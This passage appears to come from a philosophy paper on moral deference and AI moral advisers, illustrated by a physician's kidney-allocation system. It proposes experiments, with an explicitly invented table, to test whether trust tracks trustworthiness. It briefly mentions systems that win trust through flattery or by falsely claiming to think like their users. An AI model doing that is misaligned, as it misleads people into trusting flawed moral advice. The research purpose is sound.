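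Some philosophers think that people shouldn't simply accept others' moral verdicts, even when those people are reliable. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. It seems odd for this person to take a friend's word that eating animals is wrong without hearing why, though it seems fine to take the friend's word that animals can suffer. Sarah McGrath, in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), treats this oddness as something philosophers need to explain. Andow, in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed in an experiment that people think differently about testimony on moral and factual matters.

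Hills's explanation is that people should aim for moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words, work out what follows in a slightly different case, and do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told them to acts rightly, but on Hills's view the act lacks moral worth. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), Hills adds that the reluctance to defer comes from the thought that "I should make up my own mind", not just from doubt about the adviser.

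Hills allows exceptions. Children have to defer, and adults with poor judgement may have to as well. The philosopher Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and so should believe the women who point it out. The physician who keeps passing over people with convictions is in a similar position. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* also argues that ordinary people should defer in emergencies, and that deferring needn't be wrong even when it seems odd.

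Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* that people should defer to others' moral judgement when doing so lowers the risk of wronging someone. This argument seems strong for decisions about kidneys, because if the physician insists on her own judgement and gets it wrong, a patient suffers.

An AI built from the physician's own judgements might seem to avoid the objection, since she would be deferring only to herself. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed roughly this kind of adviser, software that gives moral advice "on the basis of moral criteria we input" (quoted in Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Moral Advisors*).

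Whether this works depends on what the system does. If the physician writes a rule, understands the reasons for it and has software apply it to routine cases, she is no more deferring on a moral question than a judge who asks a clerk to add up a fine. If the system reports only that patient A should get the kidney, she may have no idea why, even though the verdict came from a model of her own judgement. If the system copies the judgement she would reach with more time and information, it may recommend something she doesn't yet believe. Accepting that recommendation without understanding it would be much like accepting a wiser colleague's verdict.

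Process similarity helps people assess an AI's moral advice, because they are more likely to follow and question reasoning that resembles their own. Hills does not object to moral advice that people critically assess. But a truthful, familiar explanation only gives them the chance to assess it. The finding that good reasons persuade people no better than no reasons suggests that many wouldn't take that chance.

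Repeatedly deferring to the system may also weaken the judgement it is supposed to copy. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai discuss the risk that machines offering moral advice will make people worse at moral thinking, and argue that such machines should inspire people instead of acting as authorities. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing and adopted the AI's standards as their own. If the physician stopped judging hard cases herself, she would become worse at noticing when the system no longer reflected her values, and the developer would have no new judgements to update it with.

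### Designing for trust that follows trustworthiness

A company can use anything that raises trust, including flattery and a reputation for intelligence, if more trust is all it wants. But if it wants trust to depend on how trustworthy its systems are, it has to accept that people will trust the bad ones less. Researchers would need bad systems as well as good ones to test whether trust follows trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues proposed making a model worse and seeing whether trust falls, and this test could be extended to cover all three conditions.

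Researchers would first collect participants' considered verdicts without any AI present. They would then build a sound system and several flawed ones: one whose explanations falsely present it as similar to the participants, one that matches participants only in familiar cases, and one that copies a bias they reject on reflection. All the systems should look the same and write equally well. The researchers would measure how much more people trusted the sound system than the flawed ones. They would also count how often people followed recommendations that matched their considered verdicts and overruled those that didn't. Separately, they would change only the system's tone or reputation for intelligence, which should not change trust in its moral judgement.

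This would measure trustworthiness by each participant's own standards. For a system that serves the public, researchers would also need to include flaws that nearly everyone recognises, such as a recommendation that changes when the two patients swap places on the page.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital tests three ways of presenting a sound system and a biased one, and records how many people would let each system decide.

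| What people see | Would delegate to the sound system | Would delegate to the biased system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A message saying "This system thinks like you" | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A truthful account of every factor and its effect | 65% | 25% | 45% |

If the hospital looked only at average trust, it would choose the message, which produces as much trust in the biased system as in the sound one. It would consider the truthful account a failure, because that account produces less trust overall than no explanation.
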